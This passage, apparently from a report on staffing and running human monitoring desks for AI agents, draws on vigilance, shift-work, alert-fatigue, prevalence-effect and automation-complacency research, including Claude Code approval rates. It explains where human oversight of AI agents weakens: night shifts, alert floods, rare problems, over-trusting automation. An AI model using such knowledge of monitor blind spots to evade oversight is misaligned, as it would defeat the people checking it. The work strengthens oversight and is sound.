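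This is strong evidence against a large decline, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The best estimate is a very slight fall with each additional case. Compounded over 200 cases, the uncertainty range runs from a tiny improvement to a drop of about a fifth in the odds of detection. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found that correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases in a session. In both countries the experts seem to have raised their thresholds for flagging a case as they went on, and the Norwegians may have started from a point where this lost them more detections.

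### Reviewing alerts and watching live

The field results are milder than Mackworth's partly because the evidence stays in view. The clock hand's jump lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. A bag stays on the screen for several seconds, and a mammogram for as long as the reader wants. Mammogram readers also choose their own pace and breaks, while airport screeners change tasks often and learn at once whether they have caught an inserted threat. Mackworth found that this kind of feedback could reduce or eliminate the decline. However, the inserted threats may make the airport results look too good, because targets would otherwise be rarer, and people tend to miss rare targets more often.

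Reviewing alerts one at a time is closer to reading mammograms than to watching Mackworth's clock. A monitor who loses concentration can scroll back and reread the log, so a lapse usually delays the review rather than causing a missed case. There is no good reason to limit these reviewers to 20 minutes. The bigger risks are that their threshold for escalating drifts and that they rush when the queue is long. Among the mammogram readers, the callback rate was 44% higher at the start of a reading session than after 200 cases. A monitor might similarly escalate a borderline AI session at 9 a.m. and clear an almost identical one at 11.

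Watching a live agent for odd behavior is much more like the clock test, because the agent carries on whether or not anyone is looking. How quickly the monitor notices also matters. In an older FAA laboratory study, 52 people watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, with 16 targets always in view, and took longer to notice changes as the session went on. The effect of watching several displays is less clear. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 possible signal sources, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

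### Nights and long shifts

The reassuring airport results come from the daytime. Buser and colleagues analyzed sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., and Latscha and colleagues left out sessions between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. because little screening took place then. At night, monitors work when their bodies are ready for sleep, and many have slept badly during the day.

Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, combined studies of accidents and injuries, mostly in industry. The risk was about 18% higher on afternoon shifts than on morning shifts, and 30% higher on night shifts. It also rose over successive nights and was 36% higher on the fourth night than on the first. These figures are only a rough guide to the risk of missed alerts, since they measure accidents and injuries, but they suggest that a roster with two nights in a row is safer than one with four.

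*Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' schedules, describes a risk index that Folkard and other researchers developed. The index accounts for the type and length of a shift, the number of consecutive shifts, the length of breaks and the time since the last one. Folkard and colleagues stress that fatigue and risk follow different trends, so a manager can't judge how safe a roster is just by asking monitors how tired they feel.

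Hospitals have tested long shifts directly. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, to one with shorter shifts and fewer hours per week. Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule, including 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors.

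A larger trial had the opposite result. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), Landrigan and colleagues found that doctors in six pediatric intensive care units made 53% more serious errors on the shorter shifts. But each doctor on the shorter shifts also looked after more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this. A monitoring desk that shortens its shifts without hiring anyone could have the same problem, since its monitors would be less tired but would have longer queues.

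### The rattler

Many US air traffic controllers work a schedule known as the "rattler", which typically fits two evening shifts, two early shifts and a night shift into less than a week. Each shift tends to start earlier than the one before, which leaves little time to sleep between them. In return, controllers get 80 hours off before they start again. Mark Rosekind told reporters in April 2024 that perhaps 7 in 10 controllers work this way, according to CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024).

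Rosekind chaired a panel of three sleep and fatigue experts that the FAA asked to examine controllers' schedules. Their 114-page report, *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, listed nearly 60 items for the agency to work on. They called for 10 to 12 hours off between shifts, updated staffing models and centralized tracking of fatigue risk, as The Spokesman-Review reported in *Report cites red flags for fatigue risk among air traffic controllers*. The panel didn't propose a schedule to replace the rattler.

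The FAA (2024) responded by ordering at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a night shift, to take effect within 90 days. According to its announcement, it then agreed with the controllers' union to also guarantee 12 hours off after a night shift, limit consecutive overtime assignments and make better use of rest breaks. These are improvements, but 10 hours off may leave only about seven for sleep once a controller has driven home, eaten and driven back. Overtime has also remained high since then. Rosekind advised the agency to examine the hours controllers actually work as well as those on the roster, because the two often differ.

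### The nuclear work-hour rule

US nuclear plants follow more detailed limits, under a federal rule known as 10 CFR Part 26. The people it covers may work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any 7 days, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. They must also get 10 hours off between one shift and the next, and at least 34 hours off in a row once every nine days, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. The minimum number of days off depends on the length of their shifts, and plants may average it over a shift cycle of up to six weeks. Multiplying the remaining days by the shift length gives the longest average week that the rule allows:

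| Shift length | Minimum days off per week | Longest average week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 48 hours |
| 10 hours | 2 | 50 hours |
| 12 hours | 2.5 | 54 hours |

The nuclear industry later asked to replace the minimum days off with an average of 54 hours a week, according to the Federal Register (2011). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which enforces the rule, now allows plants to use such an average instead.

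Suppose a monitoring desk with 12-hour shifts adopted the rule. A monitor is working from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. when the night monitor calls in sick. The day monitor can stay only until midnight, when they reach 16 hours. After the 10-hour break, they can't start their next shift until 10 a.m., two hours late, and they have to stop by 8 p.m., when they reach 26 hours of work in 48. One absence leaves gaps in two shifts that somebody else has to fill, from midnight to 8 a.m. in the night shift and from 8 to 10 a.m. in the following day shift. A desk with no spare staff would have to break the rule or leave the seat empty.

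According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, plants can waive the limits for an individual only if a senior manager decides the waiver is necessary and a supervisor has assessed the person within the previous four hours and found no fatigue. The NRC can also grant a plant an exemption. In March 2026 it let the Palisades plant apply the looser limits meant for outages to some workers for 60-day periods, as PolicyRisk reported in *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026).

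The main weakness of the numerical limits is that they treat all hours alike. Six 12-hour shifts in a week total exactly 72 hours, whether worked by day or by night. The rule does require plants to schedule shifts so that their length, frequency and order don't cause impairment, but it lets plants decide how. A monitoring desk could copy the limits and add a stricter one for consecutive nights.

### Breaks, rotation and naps

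Breaks work well in the laboratory. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. In more realistic tasks, the benefits are harder to find. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners inspect simulated baggage for 60 minutes, either without stopping or with 10-minute breaks. Performance didn't fall in either group, but the breaks reduced the screeners' distress. In industrial work, by contrast, Folkard and Tucker reported that the risk of an accident roughly doubled over the two hours between breaks.

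For people who watch live agents, rotation every 20 to 30 minutes is a sensible precaution. How much working time is lost depends on what they do when they are not watching. Under the airport pattern of 20 minutes on and 10 off, a monitor who rests between turns is at the desk for 5.3 hours of an 8-hour shift, and each seat needs about 7.7 people. If monitors use the 10 minutes to review finished sessions, most of that time isn't lost. People who review alerts can probably choose their own breaks, as the mammogram readers did. Regular feedback may also help. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that it lessened the decline in vigilance, though the benefit depended on people's cognitive ability.

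None of these measures replaces sleep. A planned nap can help on night shifts. In *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX*, Rosekind and colleagues (1994) gave 12 long-haul flight crew members a 40-minute rest period in their seats, and they slept for about 26 minutes on average. In the last 90 minutes of flight, recordings of brain activity and eye movements showed 34 brief episodes of sleepiness in this group, about 3 per person. Nine crew members who had no rest period had 120 episodes, about 13 each.

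Even poor sleep seems to help. In *Scheduled napping as a countermeasure to sleepiness in air traffic controllers* (2009), Signal and colleagues gave 28 controllers a 40-minute nap period during night shifts. The controllers slept lightly and for only about 18 minutes, but they reacted faster at the end of the shift than on nights without a nap. People are often groggy just after waking, so a monitor needs some time before taking the next case. A colleague has to cover the desk for perhaps an hour in all, so naps aren't possible when only one person is on duty at night.

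## False alarms and alert overload

Alert fatigue means responding more slowly or less carefully after many harmless alerts. Monitors want more evidence before they investigate, close some types of alert unread, and eventually get someone to narrow the rule behind the alarm or switch it off. Unlike the fatigue of a night shift, alert fatigue doesn't go away with sleep, so a well-rested monitor can still miss a real problem. It is partly reasonable, because monitors have learned from experience that these alerts are usually false.

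### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

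Answering alarms only as often as they are real, known as matching, feels natural but is a poor strategy. Suppose that answering an alarm takes 1 unit of effort, ignoring a real one does harm equal to 10 units, and a quarter of alarms are real. A monitor who answers every alarm loses 1 unit per alarm, one who ignores them all loses 2.5 on average, and one who answers a random quarter loses about 2.1. If monitors can't tell which alarms are more likely to be real, the best policy is always to answer all of them or none, whichever has the lower average loss.

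In the million-run example, just under 1% of alerts were real. A monitor who opened alerts at that same rate would open 9 of the 1,009 and, picking at random, would have about an 8% chance of opening any of the 9 real ones. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, where the least reliable alarms were true 25% of the time. The students also had other work to do, whereas opening alerts is a monitor's main job. The comparison fits better where the monitor also has to watch a live agent and treats alerts as interruptions.

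### A controlled comparison of false alarm rates

How people respond to alarms from an unreliable system depends partly on whether they can check them. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, review earlier experiments in which people who knew a system was unreliable investigated its alarms more often, which took time. When they had no way to check, they tended to go along with every alarm or ignore them all.

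In an experiment, Layman and Roden had 52 volunteers, most of them novices, act as junior security analysts. Each alarm showed one user logging in from two cities in less time than it would take to travel between them. The volunteers decided whether to escalate each alarm, using a guidebook to help them recognize innocent explanations. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The researchers didn't tell the volunteers how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

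The typical participant caught about 85% of the real alarms in both groups, with no significant difference between them, but the group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. When cases queue for review, that slowdown can increase waiting times by far more than 40%. If a lone reviewer took 28 minutes per case instead of 20, with 2 cases arriving each hour, the average wait would rise from 40 minutes to six and a half hours.

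Median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second. Nearly all of the drop occurred because a larger share of the second group's alarms were false, though Layman and Roden treat it as a loss of accuracy. Their averages imply that participants wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and about 23% in the second. If the first group had kept the same escalation rates but received the second group's alarms, its precision would have been around 31%.

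The averages hint at a stricter threshold in the second group. The mean hit rate was 78% in the first group and 69% in the second. By the formulas of signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) was similar, at about 1.4 and 1.2, while the threshold (c) rose from about −0.1 to 0.1. With only 7 real alarms per person in the second group, this could easily be chance. The sessions also lasted less than an hour, so they couldn't show the effects of months of false alarms.

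### Alert types that people stop reading

People learn on the job which types of alert are nearly always harmless. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who watches a display covering nearly a thousand networked devices. The crew can fix some of the problems it shows, others need a repair depot, and some result from how the system was installed and never clear. The technician starts to close or ignore the familiar types, and eventually stops noticing the display as a whole. The paper presents this as a realistic scenario and does not test it, but the example shows why even an accurate alert does harm if nobody can act on it.

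Analysts sometimes know that they are handling alerts automatically. Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025), in *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, interviewed 12 analysts from five centers and found that they switched between careful and automatic handling to cope with the load. This is probably the only way to get through a long queue, but analysts may miss a real problem if it looks like one of the types they handle automatically.

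The best-known case of an ignored alert is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new malware detection tool raised an alarm, and a security center in Bangalore passed it to the company's main center in Minneapolis, where the staff did nothing. Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, since false alarms might have made them skeptical, but nobody has established the reason.

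### Four years of alerts at one center

Companies rarely let outsiders study their alerts. The best field measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, where a nine-person security team protects thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 115.6 million alerts that the center's network monitoring software raised between April 2018 and July 2022.

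Until August 2020, the center averaged about 134,000 alerts a day. From December 2020, with better rules, the average was just under 25,000. For this later period, the researchers worked with the center's analysts to find out what had caused the alerts:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
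| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

One break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from real attacks, so such alerts were usually even rarer in the queue than 0.01%. The other two successful attacks of the period produced 13 between them, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts. But an analyst needs to notice only one alert per attack. On a day with 24,921 alerts, a single one exposed someone who was using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency on the center's computers. The team had written the rule that triggered it after an earlier case of the same kind got past the network alerts.

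An automatic blocking system handled 45% of the alerts in the later period, which left about 13,800 a day. If all nine team members spent their whole working year reading alerts, at 1,700 hours each, they would have about 11 seconds per alert. Layman and Roden's volunteers needed 16 to 21 seconds for a much simpler judgment. The team can't have been reading alerts one at a time, so what it noticed must have depended heavily on how its software sorted and summarized them.

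In the large break-in of November 10, 2021, an attacker got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. through an account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, followed by over a thousand more from the same server. The average machine at the center raised only 0.14 alerts in four hours. An analyst recognized the attack at 7:11 a.m. and cut the server off. The delay fits a pattern in the center's records, which go back to 2002. More attacks began outside working hours than within them, but the team discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The center is open around the clock, with fewer people at night.

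Even a perfectly attentive team that relied on network alerts alone would have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks during the four years, because those 4 set off no network alert that could have revealed them. The owners of the affected accounts reported two of them, and other people or tools found the other two. Human monitors of AI agents are limited in the same way, because they can catch only what the automated monitor passes to them.

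The center's network is unusually open because researchers all over the world log in to it, and the data leave out alerts from software on individual machines. A bank's figures could be quite different. But very few centers have published such counts, and these are far more detailed than anything from a survey.

### What counts as a false alarm

Studies of security staff seem to conflict on whether false alarms matter. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security centers and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One lead analyst estimated that 99% of the alarms were false positives, but said "we still have to look at them". In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), however, 15 of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed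 said that false positives were not a major issue for their systems.

Alahmadi and colleagues designed their interviews partly to explain this contradiction, which they attribute to benign triggers. These are alerts that correctly match a rule but have an acceptable explanation, like those in the table's largest group. One analyst had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command to delete a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it might catch a real attack. Many analysts don't call such an alert a false positive, since the tool did what it was built to do. Alahmadi and colleagues found that the alerts counted in the 99% estimate were mostly benign triggers.

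An analyst could therefore have told Kokulu and colleagues that false positives were not a major problem and still have spent most of the day on alerts that needed no action. Five of their interviewees did complain about large volumes of unfiltered and irrelevant data. But this distinction only partly reconciles the two studies, because Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system labels malicious, which would include many benign triggers. Another likely reason for the different findings is that all their interviewees corrected false positives by hand as they came up, so some had probably already fixed the worst.

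The share of alerts that count as false positives depends heavily on the definition. At the supercomputing center, at most 24% of the alerts in the later period could have been software errors, because the rest correctly identified either an attack or a known harmless event. But if a false positive is any alert that doesn't belong to a successful attack, 99.99% of the center's alerts in the same months were false positives.

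The alert figures that security companies publish are weak evidence. A 2023 survey by the vendor Vectra AI, quoted by Conklin and colleagues, reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, with 83% of them false and 67% never handled. Praetorian's *Alert Fatigue and False Positives* (2026) gives 960 a day, with 50% to 80% false. Such surveys usually ask people for estimates and let them decide what counts as false. An average across companies of very different sizes is also a poor guide to any one of them, and the publishers sell products that they say reduce the problem. Vectra AI acknowledges some of this in *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, where it points out that the 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is a perception and not a measured rate.

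Benign triggers will probably be common among alerts about AI agents. An agent that deletes a folder or looks for a way around an error message may be doing exactly what an employee asked. To recognize such cases, monitors need to know about the organization as well as about AI, and they often lack that knowledge. Analysts at one center in Alahmadi and colleagues' study wasted time on strange network traffic from a new security tool because nobody had told them about it, even though the networking team sat next to them. At the supercomputing center, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a test that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. A monitoring desk could avoid some of this confusion by attaching the employee's original request to every alert.

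### Right decisions with the wrong explanation

The study by Moosmann and colleagues gives some idea of how well professionals recognize benign triggers. Each analyst had 30 minutes for six cases, four of which were harmless. The analysts made the right decision in 83% of cases but gave the actual cause in only 39% of their explanations.

The results varied greatly from case to case. All 12 analysts recognized a scheduled security scan as harmless, and 8 could say what it was, because the center's list of equipment identified the machine that ran it. In another case, a rule written for software developers had let their traffic through. Eleven analysts correctly called this harmless, but only one could explain why, and some confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal.

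Experienced staff could hardly work without a sense of what is normal, but it is also how they come to see a whole type of alert as safe. An analyst who dismisses alerts because the traffic looks familiar, rather than because they know a developer rule explains it, may not notice when similar traffic comes from a machine that the rule doesn't cover.

In the two cases that were real threats, 19 of the 24 answers were correct. Security software had already stopped both threats, and one of the weakest performers justified an answer by writing "action was prevented, it is OK". That answer may reflect a different view of what deserves attention more than a misunderstanding of the alarm. For AI agents, a blocked harmful attempt can matter as much as a successful one, because the same agent may be running in hundreds of other sessions. Instructions to monitors should state this.

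Many analysts said afterwards that they had lacked information, although nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the equipment list. They had spent about five minutes on each case and hadn't found it. Neither confidence nor experience predicted how well analysts did. One analyst finished in 18 minutes, felt very sure of the answers, and was among the three weakest.

The analysts had no backlog of other alerts, they knew they were taking part in a study, and a third of the cases were real. Their hit rate on an ordinary shift could well be lower than 83%.

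### Rules that get narrower over time

Teams that can't keep up with their alerts usually change the rules that trigger them. They call this tuning, and it often means adding an exclusion so that a rule no longer raises an alert in one situation. Tuning is often sensible, but as one manager told Kokulu and colleagues, a team can eliminate all its false positives only by missing some real incidents.

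*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced what happens to these exclusions over nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower. The paper estimates that about 87% of exclusions are still in force after three years.

Many of these exclusions may be good, and a public collection differs from the rules a company runs. It is more worrying that exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only coverage of a particular kind of attack. If maintainers were prioritizing reviews by what was at stake, they should have reviewed those exclusions sooner. Dhananjeyan and U's explanation is that whoever has to deal with the noise has a reason to add an exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing it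 later. A monitoring desk could give every exclusion an owner and an expiry date, after which the rule returns to its original form unless someone renews the exclusion.

Grouping similar alerts is less drastic than excluding them, but it can also lose information. The supercomputing center's software combined many scanning alerts from one source into a single summary that left out which machines the source had scanned. Yang and colleagues had to recover that information from separate connection records, which the center keeps for only two years. A summary for human monitors should therefore link to the original alerts.

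### Alarm limits in hospitals and industrial plants

Intensive care units have a similar problem. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored all the data from the bedside monitors of 461 patients, and trained nurses later checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms against the stored heart recordings. About 89% of the alarms were false. This is much stronger evidence than the security surveys offer, because a heart recording usually shows whether an alarm was false, and the nurses agreed with one another 95% of the time.

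*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, a study of patient monitors in four units, reports that nurses there deal with an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignore alarms or turn them off when they shouldn't. US authorities linked deaths to alarm fatigue, and in 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made safer alarm systems a national goal. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that nurses spend 35% of their working time on alarms. Nurses have an advantage over the people who monitor AI agents because they can look at the patient.

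Guides for industrial plants set numerical limits on alarms. The main ones are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. They give 12 new alarms an hour as the most that one operator can manage over the long run, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as an "alarm flood", which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers. An operator may be able to handle ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if they are simple. These limits come largely from the experience of the companies that helped write the guides, not from experiments. Many plants exceed them, and thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry.

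The supercomputing center's 13,800 remaining alerts a day come to about 570 an hour. If each person on duty handled 12 an hour, the center would need 48 seats and about 250 people to staff them, instead of its team of nine.

Twelve alerts an hour is far too many for a desk that monitors AI agents, because it allows only five minutes per alert. A plant treats too many alarms as a fault in the alarm system and has to repair it, and that rule is more useful to borrow than the hourly figure. Emerson, which makes control systems, lists further thresholds for action based on the same guides, including one that applies when the ten most frequent alarms make up more than 20% of the total. At the supercomputing center, three causes produced about 46% of all alerts in the later period: security tests by outside companies, failures in the logging software, and partner organizations' websites that ran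 on the center's own machines. Fixing those three at the source would have saved analysts far more work than training them to read faster.

### What AI triage had changed by 2026

Triage is the first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to investigate. The clearest measured change in who does this work comes from simple automation, not AI. The supercomputing center's rule-based blocking system handled 45% of alerts without a person. About 39% of those alerts were benign triggers, such as scans by security companies the center had hired. Automatic blocking saves people time, but nobody reviews its mistakes.

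Other systems learn from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one by Turcotte and colleagues that imitates analysts, closing alerts it classifies as harmless and escalating critical ones. Evaluations of such systems have reported sizable cuts in workload with few important alerts missed. But they can undercount misses if they treat analysts' decisions as correct. If analysts had learned to dismiss a certain type of alert without reading it, the software will learn to do the same, and the evaluation will not count those dismissals as misses.

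Conklin and colleagues know of only one long-term study of analysts using large language models in a working security center, by Singh and colleagues in 2025. The analysts used the models mainly to make sense of what they were looking at and to gather context, and seldom asked for a verdict. This could help with the problem Moosmann and colleagues found, which was that analysts often missed relevant facts that were available to them.

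There is still little evidence from real workplaces. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies and found that most used public datasets or simulations, and only a small share had tested their systems in a working center. Their stronger examples include a randomized trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for analysts, but they rank it below independent field studies because it comes from the vendor. As late as October 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* described reliable first-line triage by AI agents as largely unexplored. Field studies also take time to appear, so most describe older and weaker models than those available by the end of 2026.

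The case for AI triage therefore still rests mainly on favorable arithmetic. Suppose a second AI model reads the 1,009 alerts in the million-run example before any person does, with a hit rate of 90%, a false alarm rate of 10%, and mistakes unrelated to the first monitor's. It would pass on about 108 alerts, 8 of them real. At 20 minutes each, people could review them in 36 hours instead of 336, and one alert in 13 would be real instead of one in 112. On average, though, the second model would close about one of the 9 real cases, and nobody would see it unless someone regularly checked a sample of closed alerts.

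## Rare problems and reliable automation

In the million-run example, about 12 out of 13 alerts would be harmless even with a second AI model sorting them. People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They also check a system less once it has usually been right, which is called automation complacency. Both can affect monitors even when they are well rested and have short queues.

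### Missing what rarely appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated the prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts.

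Trained people have the same problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. In the most convincing test, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

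Even when problems are common overall, particular kinds can be rare. In Airport Scanner, a mobile game, players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognize. Still, a monitor who reliably catches a common kind of misbehavior could easily miss a kind that turns up once a year.

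Demanding more evidence when problems are rare can be reasonable. If half the pictures contain a target and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold for a searcher with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 catches 93% of the targets, the same as in the 2005 experiment. If only 1% contain one, the best threshold catches just 49%, because a more lenient one would cause too many false alarms. By this standard, the volunteers' 70% was higher than it should have been. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold again catches 93%. The prevalence effect therefore does the most damage in jobs where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, such as cancer screening and probably AI monitoring.

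### Searching less or demanding more evidence

A searcher can miss a rare target by giving up before finding it, or by looking at it and deciding it is harmless. Psychologists disagree about how much each error contributes to the misses.

The evidence for a stricter threshold is extensive. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't differ significantly. The true effect may be smaller, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Most studies used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, so there is less evidence about the rates below 1% that a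 monitoring desk might see.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered the simpler explanation that people get used to answering "absent" and press the wrong key. Their participants caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an experiment that suggests that haste isn't the whole cause. When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms, as a threshold shift would predict, but they didn't answer "present" any faster.

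People do search less when targets are rare, though. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects per picture as targets became rarer. Other eye-tracking studies found that people were more likely to dismiss a target they had looked straight at if it was rare. People therefore miss rare targets both by not looking at them and by looking at them and dismissing them.

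Boredom may explain some of this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In displays that contained a T, people's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and people missed more targets when their minds wandered. Once the researchers accounted for wandering, prevalence usually added little to their predictions. They don't conclude that wandering explains everything, because the competing statistical models often fitted almost equally well and two decades of research suggest that prevalence also has a direct effect.

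These explanations call for different remedies at a monitoring desk. Monitors who give up too early may need a short list of logs to open before they can clear a case. Those who read everything and still clear it need clearer criteria for escalation. But the effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including making people answer more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

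Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every picture whether they were right made the prevalence effect larger, probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. In some tasks, such as identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. Human monitors seldom learn about their misses, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect on them. But they do learn that nearly every alert they investigate is harmless, which may be enough to raise their thresholds for judging something a problem.

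### Rare attacks in an email inbox

In the experiment closest to security work, Sawyer and Hancock gave participants a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 per person). At the 1% rate, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer. Individual scores at the lowest rate are very rough because each person received only three attacks, but the pattern matches the results from visual search.

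Sawyer and Hancock call this a paradox because software that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. The software can still help. Suppose that 1,000 emails include 50 attacks and a reader misses 10% of them, so 5 succeed. A filter removes 40 of the attacks, which leaves 10, or about 1% of the remaining mail. If the reader now misses 30%, 3 succeed. The filter has reduced successful attacks by 40%, rather than the 80% expected if the reader still missed only 10%. Estimating the safety of an AI control scheme by multiplying the miss rates of its parts can lead to the same error if the human miss rate was measured when problems were common.

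### Trusting a system that is usually right

People miss rare targets even without automation. Complacency develops when people share the work with a machine and adjust their effort to how reliable it has been. This is sensible in moderation, because rechecking everything would defeat the purpose of the machine. But people can keep cutting back on checks until they no longer notice when the machine fails.

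The classic experiment is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated system that dealt with engine malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Volunteers spotted 33% of the malfunctions that the constant system missed, compared with 82% of those that the alternating system missed. The problem disappeared when supervising the engine was their only task. This is somewhat reassuring for dedicated monitors, but less so for anyone who watches a live agent while working through a queue of alerts.

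Professional pilots make similar mistakes. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* gives an error rate of around 55% in flight-simulator scenarios where pilots could have caught the automation's mistake by checking information in front of them. The article doesn't identify the studies, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Training helps somewhat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the software during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not thoroughly enough. Warnings seem to help less. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and that instructions don't prevent people from following bad automated advice. The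 European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation, but awareness alone probably changes little.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

The largest body of data on people who check AI agents comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of "approval fatigue", reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. However, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks.

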